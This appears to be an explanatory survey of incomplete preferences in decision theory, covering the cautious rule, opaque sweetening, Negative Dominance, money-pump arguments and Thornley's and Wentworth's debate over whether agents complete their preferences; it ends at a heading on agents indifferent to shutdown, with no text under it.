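If x is not better than p even when x is certain, then mixing both with something else, which removes that certainty, should not make x better. In the common-ratio problem, anyone who finds B at least as good as A must find D at least as good as C. The axiom therefore allows someone to prefer A to B and D to C, but it rules out preferring B to A and C to D.

The cautious rule has this property. If Ines found B at least as good as A, the lowest certainty equivalent of B would be at least $3,000, so B would be at least as good as A under every one of her functions. Ranking by any single function satisfies independence, so D would also be at least as good as C under every function, and D's lowest certainty equivalent would be at least as high as C's. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a ranking of money lotteries follows the cautious rule, with a continuous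 V, if and only if it is complete, transitive and continuous, ranks larger sums above smaller ones, and satisfies negative certainty independence.

Weighted utility does not satisfy this axiom in general, even with weights that lead to the choice of A and D. When $0 has a weight of 2, B is exactly as good as a sure sum S with a utility of 0.667. If we mix each with a 75 per cent chance of $4,000, the mixture with B is worth 0.905 and the one with S is worth 0.917. Negative certainty independence requires the mixture with B to be at least as good as the one with S.

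Their second derivation starts from an agent's incomplete ranking with an expected multi-utility representation. They look for what they call a cautious completion, a complete and transitive ranking that meets two main conditions. It must keep all of the agent's existing weak preferences. And if she does not find a lottery at least as good as some sure sum, it must rank the sure sum at least as high as the lottery. They prove that exactly one such completion exists, and that it is the cautious rule applied to her original set of utility functions.

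Ines's choice between A and B shows why. Before she completes her ranking, she prefers B to any sure sum below $2,843 and prefers any sure sum above $3,200 to B. She can't compare B with the sums in between. If she takes the sure sum whenever she is in doubt, B is worth $2,843 to her. By the same reasoning, C is worth $750 and D is worth $800. By transitivity, she then prefers D to C, although neither is a sure thing.

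Gilboa and colleagues used a parallel argument to complete a ranking based on several probability distributions. In their argument, an agent who is in doubt takes an option that pays the same whatever happens, so she values each option at its lowest expected utility.

Caution is one way to complete a ranking, and Bewley's inertia assumption is another. Under inertia, Ines would keep whichever gamble she already had. If she owned B, she would refuse to exchange it for A, and if she owned C, she would refuse to exchange it for D, so the direction of the pattern would depend on what she started with. An agent in doubt might also have no fixed habit.

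### How well caution explains the pattern

The cautious rule rules out choosing B and C together, but it does not guarantee the choice of A and D. Suppose we replace the first two lines of Ines's second function with one straight line from $0 to $3,000. B is then worth about $2,824, still less than $3,000. But D is now worth $706, while C is still worth $750, so she chooses A and C, and her choices between these gambles satisfy expected utility theory. To get A and D, we need a set in which no single function gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery. Her original functions meet this condition because the linear one gives lower values for C and D, and the other gives a lower value for B.

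This dependence on the shape of the functions can explain why Allais-type choices are less frequent when the stakes are small, a pattern found in several experiments, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note. Both of Ines's original functions are linear up to $800, so if we divide all the prizes by ten, she values each gamble at its average payout. B is then worth $320 and A $300, so she chooses B and D. Theories in which the agent transforms only the probabilities, such as rank-dependent utility, have trouble explaining the pattern.

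The evidence on certainty itself is less favourable. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite experiments in which violations of expected utility became rarer when no option was certain. In one by John Conlisk, the violation rate fell from about 50 per cent to about 32 per cent. But they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested negative certainty independence comprehensively. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen have since tested independence with lotteries from all over the probability triangle. They found that violations in the direction opposite to the certainty effect were much more common than violations consistent with it.

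The reverse common-consequence effect, which McGranaghan and colleagues found over much of their range, is also a problem for the cautious rule. People who show it prefer B′, the mixture of 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, to A, but prefer C to D. Under the rule, anyone who prefers B′ to A must rate B above A under every utility function, so they must find D at least as good as C. A habit of taking the sure thing may help to explain choices between gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's, but it is a poor general description of how people choose under risk.

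Even where the rule fits people's choices, it doesn't show that their preferences are incomplete. Someone who can't compare A with B and defaults to the sure sum makes the same choices as someone with complete preferences who satisfies negative certainty independence. The choices also don't reveal how large the gaps in a person's ranking are. Suppose we give Ines a third utility function, the square of her linear one. It never gives the lowest certainty equivalent, so none of her choices change. But its certainty equivalent for B is $3,578, so B is now incomparable with a sure $3,400, which she used to prefer to B and still chooses.

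## Choosing between gambles whose prizes are incomparable

An agent who cannot compare two options may fall back on a habit such as caution or inertia. She may not need to if the options are gambles, because two gambles with incomparable prizes can still differ in a way that seems to make one of them the right choice. Philosophers disagree about which differences matter, and some of the principles they appeal to conflict with independence or with incompleteness.

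### Opaque sweetening

The would-be musician cannot compare law with music, and a small pay rise in either career does not change this. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) calls attitudes like hers "insensitive to mild sweetening". Suppose a coin toss will decide her career, and she can choose between two gambles.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | law | music |
| Sweetened | music + $1 | law + $1 |

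Philosophers call this a case of opaque sweetening, because she has to choose before she knows which career each gamble will bring.

If she looks only at her chances, the sweetened gamble is better, because both gambles give her an even chance of each career and the sweetened one adds a dollar to whichever she gets. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it is at least as likely as the other to yield something she finds at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to. Both gambles have a 50 per cent chance of a prize at least as good as law, but only the sweetened gamble has any chance of one at least as good as law + $1. The same is true of music and music + $1. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, rationality therefore requires her to prefer the sweetened gamble.

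If she compares the gambles state by state, she has no preference in either state. On heads she would get music + $1 instead of law, and on tails law + $1 instead of music. The principle behind this comparison is that if an agent may lack a preference for one gamble's prize in every state, then she may lack a preference for that gamble. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call it statewise maximality in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. By this principle, the musician may take the plain gamble.

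Expected multi-utility and weighted utility describe a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities. This disagreement can't arise in either theory, because it makes no difference which prize goes with heads. Someone who defends the plain gamble has to say that the pairing of prizes with coin outcomes can matter, even to a person who doesn't care how the coin lands.

### The case for permitting either gamble

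Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, imagines a donor who must deliver cash to one of two charities, a meals programme for homeless people or an arts programme in a poor school. She knows that the two donations would be on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but she has forgotten which is which. As she gets into her car, she sees a traveller carrying a heavy suitcase east, and she could give him a lift if she drove that way.

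Suppose we represent the values by a set of functions, each of which scores the meals donation at some x and the arts donation at some y. The lift adds a little to either score. If each office is equally likely to be in the east, driving west has an expected value of 0.5x + 0.5y, and driving east has a higher expected value under every function. But the donor also knows that driving east won't lead to a better result than driving west, wherever the offices are.

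Schoenfield concludes that the donor may drive west. Expected value is useful to the donor only as a guide to value, so it should not rule out a choice when she is certain that the alternative would be no better. Schoenfield criticizes theories that rule out such choices for "an expected-value fetish". Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar principle for incomplete preferences in the same year.

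The musician could also appeal to what she will think later. Once she knows how the coin landed, she will have no preference between the two gambles, so it seems strange to insist that she have one now. According to a review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare calls the rule based on this thought Deferentialism. It allows an agent to defer to the judgement of her better-informed self. Under the rival rule, Prospectism, she should choose the gamble with the best prospects, meaning the best distribution of probabilities over prizes. Hare cautiously sides with Prospectism.

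### The case for taking the dollar

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) presents one of Hare's arguments for the sweetened gamble. The argument uses a third gamble that pays law + $1 on heads and music + $1 on tails. This gamble is better than the plain one however the coin lands. It also offers the same chances of the same prizes as the sweetened gamble, so the musician should be indifferent between those two. By transitivity, she should then prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

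Anyone who permits the plain gamble has to reject a step of this argument. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody 2019) argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Doody also thinks that intransitive preferences expose an agent to a more serious money pump (a series of trades that loses her money) than incomplete preferences do. A defender of the plain gamble could keep transitivity by saying that the musician can't compare two gambles that offer the same chances of the same careers. This is hard to believe when they differ only in which side of a fair coin goes with which career.

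Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some of their outcomes are incomparable. Lederman finds this a convincing answer to the charge of fetishism. With stochastic dominance, we can require the sweetened gamble without appealing to expected value.

Francis and Gustafsson reply to both arguments for the plain gamble. Against the argument from deference, they reply that we often should not adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. Suppose that one gamble pays law + $1 on heads and law on tails, while another pays law on heads and law + $1 on tails. The musician knows that she will not be indifferent between them once the coin has landed, yet she should be indifferent now. Or suppose that she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all. She knows that she will end up preferring one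 of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational for her to bet. A defender of deference would have to explain why we should defer to a future lack of preference but not to these other attitudes.

Schoenfield's argument rests on the idea that only outcomes ultimately matter. One way to make this precise leads to a cycle. It counts a state in a gamble's favour when the gamble's prize in that state is preferred, and as neutral when neither prize is preferred. In the next table, each state has a probability of one-third.

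| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | law + $1 | music | law |
| Y | law | law + $1 | music |
| Z | music | law | law + $1 |

X beats Y because X is better in state 1 and neither is better in the other states. Likewise, Y beats Z because of state 2, and Z beats X because of state 3. So a state in which the musician has no preference is not neutral.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at the considerations that make outcomes attractive. Law pays better and music is more fulfilling. In the original choice, the sweetened gamble is more fulfilling on heads and the plain gamble is more fulfilling by the same amount on tails, so fulfilment favours neither. The difference in basic pay cancels out in the same way. Only the extra dollar is left, and it favours the sweetened gamble. The musician can reach this conclusion without deciding how much fulfilment is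 worth in money.

### The sure-thing argument

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the musician should not care which career goes with heads. They call her coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if she is indifferent between a gamble that gives the first on heads and the second on tails, and a gamble that swaps them. Their argument uses transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles give the same prize. It also uses three equally likely states and a third career, a dreary job that is worse than both law and music in every respect she cares about.

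| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | law | music | dreary job |
| G2 | dreary job | music | law |
| G3 | music | dreary job | law |
| G4 | music | law | dreary job |

1. Law is better than the dreary job in every respect, so there is nothing hard about comparing them. She should be coin-flip indifferent between the two, and likewise between music and the dreary job.
2. G1 and G2 both give music in state 2. Elsewhere they only swap law and the dreary job, so she is indifferent between G1 and G2.
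3. G2 and G3 both give law in state 3 and otherwise swap music and the dreary job. G3 and G4 both give music in state 1 and otherwise swap law and the dreary job. So she is indifferent between G2 and G3, and between G3 and G4.
4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give the dreary job in state 3, so we can ignore that state. What remains is a swap of law and music, so she is coin-flip indifferent between law and music.

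She must therefore be indifferent between the plain gamble and one that pays music on heads and law on tails. The sweetened gamble is a dollar better than the swapped one whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain one.

Critics might say that step 1 assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the doubts about stochastic dominance arise only when prizes are incomparable, and step 1 is about prizes that are easy to compare. Anyone who rejects step 1 would have to give up reasoning from chances almost entirely. The sure-thing principle is more controversial, because it rules out Allais's pattern of choices. But theories such as weighted utility, which permit that pattern, already imply that two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good, so their supporters don't need the argument.

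Strangely, one gamble can stochastically dominate another and still be likely to turn out worse. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody defends Prospectism against the complaint that it can require an option that could not turn out better, but he thinks it is a worse problem that the required option may also be likely to turn out worse. Suppose a draw has five equally likely results. One gamble pays, in order, law, law + $2, law + $4, law + $6 and music. The other pays music + $1, law + $1, law + $3, law + $5 and law + $7. The second gamble stochastically dominates because it offers each of the first one's prizes with an extra dollar. But it leaves the musician a dollar worse off in three of the five results, and she doesn't prefer its prize in either of the others.

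Considering pay and fulfilment separately makes this easier to accept. When the first and last results are taken together, the differences between law and music cancel out, leaving the second gamble $8 ahead. It loses only $3 across the three results in the middle. The musician has good reason to choose it, although she could not tell from any single result that she was right.

### Mira's game

Lederman's puzzle would remain even if everyone agreed about the sweetened gamble. In it, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, which she loves for different reasons. She does not rank trading two marbles for four matchsticks against keeping what she has. Trading two marbles for five matchsticks would be better, but she can't rank that against keeping what she has either, so she is not indifferent. She also does not rank trading two matchsticks for four marbles against keeping what she has.

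Now we offer Mira a coin toss. On heads she makes the trade that gains matchsticks, and on tails the one that gains marbles. Her expected gain in matchsticks is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, and her expected gain in marbles is also 1. She values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last one of its kind, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. Since she would gladly accept a free marble and a free matchstick, it seems she should prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has.

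The argument against preferring the game uses a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of the first gamble's possible prizes to at least one of the second's. The principle applies only to people who, like Mira, neither enjoy nor dislike coin tosses for their own sake. Mira prefers neither trade to her present collection, so she should not prefer the game to it. If we let her choose among the two trades and her present collection, she would be unable to choose. It would be odd if she had a clear preference once we replaced the two trades with a coin toss between them.

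Lederman points out that when preferences are complete, Negative Dominance reduces to a principle that everyone accepts, namely that if every prize of one gamble is at least as good as every prize of another, then the first gamble is at least as good as the second. Negative Dominance is also weaker than statewise maximality, because it ignores which prizes occur together. It does not permit the musician to reject the sweetened gamble, since music + $1 is better than music. For Mira, by contrast, switching heads and tails changes nothing, because her present collection is the same either way.

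### How independence leads to the game

Lederman shows that we can reach the first argument's conclusion by averaging only one kind of object at a time. This responds to the objection that the argument makes a simple mistake, since Mira never receives the average of the two trades. If a game's prizes all contain the same number of marbles, she should be indifferent between the game and a sure prize with that many marbles and the game's average number of matchsticks. The same goes for marbles when the number of matchsticks is fixed. This is what it means for her to value each kind steadily and to be neutral about risk.

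The next table shows two games played with a four-sided die.

| Roll | Die game | Improved die game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | −4 marbles, +4 matchsticks |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between that gamble and her present collection. The same is true of an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
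2. The die game is an even mixture of these two gambles. By independence, she is also indifferent between the die game and her present collection.
3. The improved die game adds four marbles to roll 2 and four matchsticks to roll 4, and changes nothing else. So she prefers it to the die game, and therefore to her present collection.
4. In the improved game, rolls 2 and 3 both gain four marbles. Between them they lose two matchsticks on average, so an even chance of the two is as good as the trade of two matchsticks for four marbles.
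5. Rolls 1 and 4 both gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles on average, so an even chance of those is as good as the trade of two marbles for four matchsticks.
6. By independence, the improved die game is as good as an even chance of the two trades, which is the coin-toss game. So Mira prefers the coin-toss game to her present collection.

This contradicts Negative Dominance. Expected multi-utility implies independence, so anyone who represents Mira's preferences that way must also conclude that she prefers the game. Lederman proves similar results with much weaker assumptions about how she values the objects and about her attitude to risk, so the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the example. It does require her to be stuck over both trades but not over their midpoint, a gain of one of each. Lederman finds this plausible because someone who can't rank trades in one direction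 usually can't rank them in the other.

Supporters of statewise maximality already have an answer, because their principle permits Mira to refuse the game. But the principle causes trouble even when each gamble involves only one kind of object. Suppose Mira is choosing between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The matchstick gamble is worth nothing on average and the marble gamble is worth one marble, so she should choose the marble gamble. Yet however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the marble outcome to the matchstick outcome, so statewise maximality permits her to choose the matchstick gamble.

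Deferentialism does even worse, because it lets an agent use one exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks if the coin lands heads and a different one if it lands tails. If she can't rank any trade between the two, she may treat matchsticks as almost worthless on heads and valuable on tails. She may then turn down a bet in which she would win a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose one on tails.

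### Giving up independence

Lederman builds a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops independence. It requires an agent to value a gamble at the average of its prizes only when she can rank every pair of them. For example, an even chance of gaining four of each object or losing two of each has the same average as Mira's game. She prefers the gain to the loss, so she must be indifferent between this gamble and a sure gain of one of each. She cannot rank the two trades in her own game, so she need not value it at its average. The theory also includes stochastic dominance, so the musician must still take the dollar. Lederman proves that all these requirements are consistent with preferences like Mira's.

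Any such theory has to reject step 2 or step 6 of the derivation. Lederman thinks step 6 is the more plausible one to reject, but has no good explanation of why independence should fail there. Under betweenness, a mixture of two equally good gambles is just as good as either, which supports step 2 but not step 6. So weighted utility might seem to help.

However, the usual reason for weakening independence is that people may reasonably be averse to risk. Theories such as weighted utility allow this aversion but don't require it, so they also allow someone to satisfy independence. Mira has no aversion to risk, so a defender of Negative Dominance has to explain why even she must violate independence. Lederman also doesn't know whether weak substitution is consistent with the rest of the new theory.

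### Giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They imagine someone choosing between two pay packages for a new job. The plain package is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the mystery package gives her $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the plain package. If she values money and holiday linearly, she would presumably choose the plain package. But she may not prefer it to a sure $100,000 with 55 days, or to a sure $200,000 with 5 days. If so, her choice would violate Negative Dominance.

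The job offer has the same structure as Mira's game, except that the sure option is the attractive one. It won't persuade someone who has already decided that Mira may refuse, but it adds an explanation. The employee cares about money and holiday, and she cares about an overall ranking of packages only because it reflects those two things. On this view, Negative Dominance gives too much weight to the overall ranking and too little to what the ranking is based on.

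Lederman replies that averages leave out how the good and bad features go together. In a single game, Mira can't gain marbles without losing matchsticks, and that might matter to her. But it is unclear why it should if her interest in marbles doesn't depend on how many matchsticks she has. The long-run argument against risk aversion also applies here, though again it is weaker for a single game. If she played a hundred times, and could borrow whenever she ran out, she would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more marbles and more matchsticks than she started with.

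Lederman suggests another explanation, based on vagueness. Perhaps each trade is either better or worse for Mira than her present collection, but it is unsettled which. Suppose a marble is worth m and a matchstick s, both positive. The two trades change the value of her collection by 4s − 2m and 4m − 2s. These add up to 2s + 2m, so at least one trade is an improvement whatever the values are. The game has an expected gain of s + m, so it could be definitely better than her collection even though neither trade is definitely better. This explanation helps someone who, like Broome, thinks hard comparisons are vague, but not someone who thinks neither trade is better at all.

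### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) derive a similar conflict without assuming independence or anything about averages. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, not about anyone's preferences. Suppose a life in law and a life in music are incomparable, and a coin will decide the careers of two people, Priya and Tom.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
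|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Priya law, Tom music | Priya music, Tom law |
| Matched | Priya law with a small rise, Tom law | both music |

Tom and Priya each have an even chance of either career under both lotteries, but under the matched lottery Priya's legal career comes with a rise. The matched lottery is therefore better for Priya and equally good for Tom, so it seems better overall. This reasoning relies on an ex ante Pareto principle, which judges a lottery by each person's prospects before the coin lands. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak version called Personal Good. It applies only when each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries, and it counts one prospect as better than another only when the first stochastically dominates the second.

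Negative Dominance implies the opposite. If law and music are incomparable for one person, then two outcomes that differ only in which of these careers that person has should be incomparable too. So an outcome where both people have the same career is incomparable with one where they have different careers. A small enough rise for Priya does not change this. Neither result of the matched lottery is better than either result of the mixed one, so the matched lottery cannot be better.

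Two lawyers, one with a pay rise, are not better than a lawyer and a musician merely because the change is better for one person and worse for nobody. That reasoning treats the incomparable change from musician to lawyer as if it made no difference. Applied to three people instead of three states, it produces the same cycle as gambles X, Y and Z.

The argument also applies to other kinds of incomparability. We can replace a life in music with not existing at all, which some philosophers hold to be incomparable with certain lives. We can also replace Priya and Tom with two groups, if exchanging one distribution of welfare for another within a group always makes outcomes incomparable. The argument therefore covers views on which total welfare and equality have no exact rate of exchange. Lederman's theory does not avoid the argument, which never uses independence.

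### Ways to resist

Tarsney and colleagues present their result as an argument that such outcomes are comparable. They also mention a good reason to hesitate. Whether a life in law is better than one in music seems a more basic question than how to rank lotteries over those lives, so it would be surprising if principles about lotteries settled it. Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population, even when the ranking of outcomes is complete. At least one of them is therefore false as a universal principle.

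One way to keep incomparability is to reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. Suppose one lottery gives two people one unit of welfare each on heads and nothing on tails. A second lottery uses the coin to choose one of them, who gets slightly more than one unit while the other gets nothing. Each person's prospects are better under the second lottery, so Personal Good favours it, even though it guarantees inequality. This objection has little to do with incomparability, though, and it doesn't clearly help with Priya and Tom. Instead of giving Priya a rise in the matched lottery, we can make one of the careers in the mixed lottery slightly worse. Personal Good then favours a lottery under which they always have equally good lives.

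Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is more natural for someone who believes in incomparability. That would also mean giving up the stronger principle that Schoenfield defends, as do Bales, Cohen and Handfield. To soften the loss, they suggest a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if every admissible way of filling in the missing comparisons ranks some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completed ranking to another.

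The matched lottery passes this test. If a completed ranking places law at least as high as music, two lawyers, one of them with a rise, are better than one lawyer and one musician. If it places music above law, two musicians are better. Mira's game also passes, because one of the trades is an improvement at any exchange rate. No preference based on agreement among several utility functions can violate the weaker principle, because if a gamble has a higher expected utility under some function, at least one of its prizes must have a higher utility under that function than at least one of the other gamble's prizes.

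## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losing sequences of choices

A series of choices can leave the would-be musician worse off even when each choice seems harmless. Suppose she holds an offer of the legal career with the small pay rise, L⁺. A broker proposes to exchange it for the musical career, M, and she agrees, since she prefers neither to the other. The broker then proposes to exchange M for the legal career without the rise, L. She again has no preference, so she agrees. She now has L, which she likes less than the L⁺ she started with.

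A series of trades like this is a money pump. If incomplete preferences make an agent accept one, and a rational agent never would, then rational preferences must be complete. Gustafsson (2022) defends this conclusion in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but he needs a more complicated pump than the broker's two trades.

### Why cycles are easier to exploit

Philosophers first used money pumps against cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. A trader makes her up to three offers, stopping when she accepts one. The first is to pay a dollar and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C.

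In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that a person who strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can be money-pumped even if she sees all the offers coming. She starts with A and is first offered A minus a dollar. If she refuses, she is offered B in exchange for A, and if she refuses again, C. At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A minus a dollar and B, and she pays the dollar if she prefers A to B by more than that. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer, but her strict preferences forced each step.

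The musician need not lose, because she may refuse the broker's second trade and keep music. The broker has then only exchanged one career for another and may gain nothing. Gustafsson therefore calls the two-trade pump "non-forcing" and regards it as a poor way to exploit anyone.

He also thinks that she can avoid it by refusing the first trade. He argues that taking both trades is clearly a mistake, and that the mistake can't be the second trade, because at that point she turns down nothing she prefers. It must be the first, where she gave up something better than what she ended up with. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first trade is a mistake even if she goes on to keep music. The general rule is precautionary, and says that an agent should not give up an option to face a later choice that might leave her with something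 worse and can't leave her with anything better.

### The four-offer pump

Precaution protects the musician from the first scheme but exposes her to a longer one. She now starts with law, and the broker makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law, minus $1 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | law, minus $2 | she gets offer 3 |
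| 3 | music | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | music, minus $1 | she keeps law |

Suppose she can't rank law against music, and losing a dollar or two on either side doesn't change this. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

1. At offer 4, she can't rank music minus $1 against law, so she might choose either.
2. At offer 3, accepting gives her music. Refusing might leave her with music minus $1, which is worse, or with law, which is not better. Precaution tells her to accept.
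3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between law minus $2 and music. She can't rank these, so she might choose either.
4. At offer 1, accepting gives her law minus $1. Refusing might leave her with law minus $2, which is worse, or with music, which is not better. Precaution tells her to accept.

So she pays a dollar for a career she already had. The broker could extract a large sum by repeating this scheme many times.

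### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the musician knows every offer in advance and expects to choose rationally later. It also assumes that she may rationally take any option as long as she prefers no alternative to it, and that if two options stay unranked after a small loss to one, they also stay unranked after some small loss to the other. Finally, it assumes that her preferences are irrational if they would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, even if she never meets a broker.

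The most disputed assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this assumption, the musician may remember that she once had L⁺, but this can't count against taking L now. According to Gustafsson, the lost option gives her no reason to choose one way rather than the other. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes the arguments to be about agents who can't remember, but Gustafsson says he doesn't assume this.

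Separability also supports precaution. A musician who is certain that she would refuse offer 4 seems to risk nothing by refusing the first three. Gustafsson answers that taking offer 4 would still be rational once she got there, so her certainty doesn't excuse those refusals. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because it is hard to see why she should pay to avoid an offer she knows she would refuse.

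Whether the argument works also matters for transitivity and continuity, because Gustafsson's book uses completeness as a premise in its arguments for both. He had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

### Three rules that avoid the loss

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never choose anything she likes less than that option. After giving up L⁺ for music, the musician would refuse L. In the four-offer scheme, she would refuse law minus $2 because she had turned down law minus $1, and refuse music minus $1 because she had turned down music. Knowing this, she can safely refuse the first offer and end up with law or music without paying anything.

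Gustafsson objects that an option the agent gave up "should not concern you" once it has gone. We usually criticise people for dwelling on sunk costs when it makes them act against their present preferences, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's rule never makes an agent do that, because it only settles choices between options she doesn't rank. Someone with cyclic preferences could also plan to refuse every offer, but to carry out the plan she would have to keep A at the end when she prefers C.

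Gustafsson considers a policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He grants that the policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan without preferring to. He may be right, but an agent can follow a policy that rationality permits and does not require. Thornley distinguishes the claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the prediction that advanced AI systems will satisfy it. An AI system that reliably followed the policy would avoid the money pump even if rationality did not require it to follow the policy.

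Under another rule, Bewley's inertia, the musician trades only for something she strictly prefers to what she has. The economist Michael Mandler has defended this as a rational way to choose with incomplete preferences. Because each trade is an improvement, no series of trades can leave her worse off than when she started, provided her strict preferences are transitive. But she may miss a gain. Suppose she starts with L, and the broker will offer her L⁺ only if she first accepts M. She refuses M because she doesn't strictly prefer it to L, so she never gets the chance to take L⁺.

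To avoid this loss too, Thornley suggests choosing between whole plans. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good according to all her utility functions and better according to at least one. She may pick any remaining sequence.

| Rule | Starts with L⁺, is offered M and then L | Starts with L, is offered M and then L⁺ |
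|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something better | keeps L⁺ | keeps L |
| Never settle for less than an option turned down | ends with L⁺ or M | may end with L, M or L⁺ |
| Choose an undominated plan | ends with L⁺ or M | ends with M or L⁺ |

### Whether the rules make preferences complete

An agent who follows Thornley's rules might come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Once the musician has given up L⁺ for M, she will refuse L, just like someone who prefers music. The more options she turns down, the more her earlier choices determine her later ones. In any single sequence with known prizes, an observer can find a complete ranking that puts the result she chose at the top.

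However, her choices across several occasions can reveal the gap in her preferences. Suppose she swaps law for music, swaps music back for law, and then refuses music with a pay rise. She never ends up with an option she likes less than one she turned down. By the small-improvement test, though, no complete and transitive ranking fits these choices. Thornley grants that a long enough history could in principle fill every gap, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

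Inertia has a different drawback. People's choices depend on what they start with, as with Ines and her gambles, so an observer might think that two people with the same preferences have different tastes.

### Wentworth and Lorell's pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. They treat such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto any trade. Wentworth had earlier argued that such a committee is safe from exploitation and need not maximise any utility function, but he changed his mind because the members can make a contract with each other.

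In their example, John and David share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. Both might gain if each gave up his veto, since they could then swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

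The contract has to be fair to both of them. Suppose that on 20 per cent of evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 40 per cent they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes completely, they would have anchovy less often, and David might lose out. So John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. In expectation, 20 per cent of evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. They have anchovy as often as before, and the net effect is that pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 per cent of evenings, which both of them want.

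Wentworth and Lorell show that suitable probabilities exist whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, which is the pattern in the small-improvement test. If no three options form this pattern, a single utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable once such contracts are possible. They list as weaknesses in their argument that John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and that the two ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

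Thornley's reply focuses on this last point. If the committee knows that swapping mushroom for anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, the Caprice Rule already rules out staying with mushroom, so a contract adds nothing. If the committee doesn't look ahead, it never learns that it missed the pepperoni and has no reason to change. Sami Petersen supported Thornley with a formal proof that agents can keep incomplete preferences without carrying out dominated plans. A designer who looks ahead might still complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't, but that wouldn't show that the agent would complete them itself.

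Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades will come. Suppose the musician has L and can swap it for M, after which there is an even chance the broker will offer L⁺ for M. If she would accept, the swap gives her an even chance of ending up with L⁺ or M. Thornley points out that she may be unable to rank this lottery against L, in which case she may keep L without choosing a dominated plan.

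How she picks still matters. If she tosses a coin to decide between keeping law and moving to music for good, she has an even chance of ending up with L or M. She would do better to move to music and accept L⁺ if it comes. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent who picks at random can sometimes gain by planning how to randomise. But she can do this by comparing plans that include coin tosses, without forming any preference between law and music.

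### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

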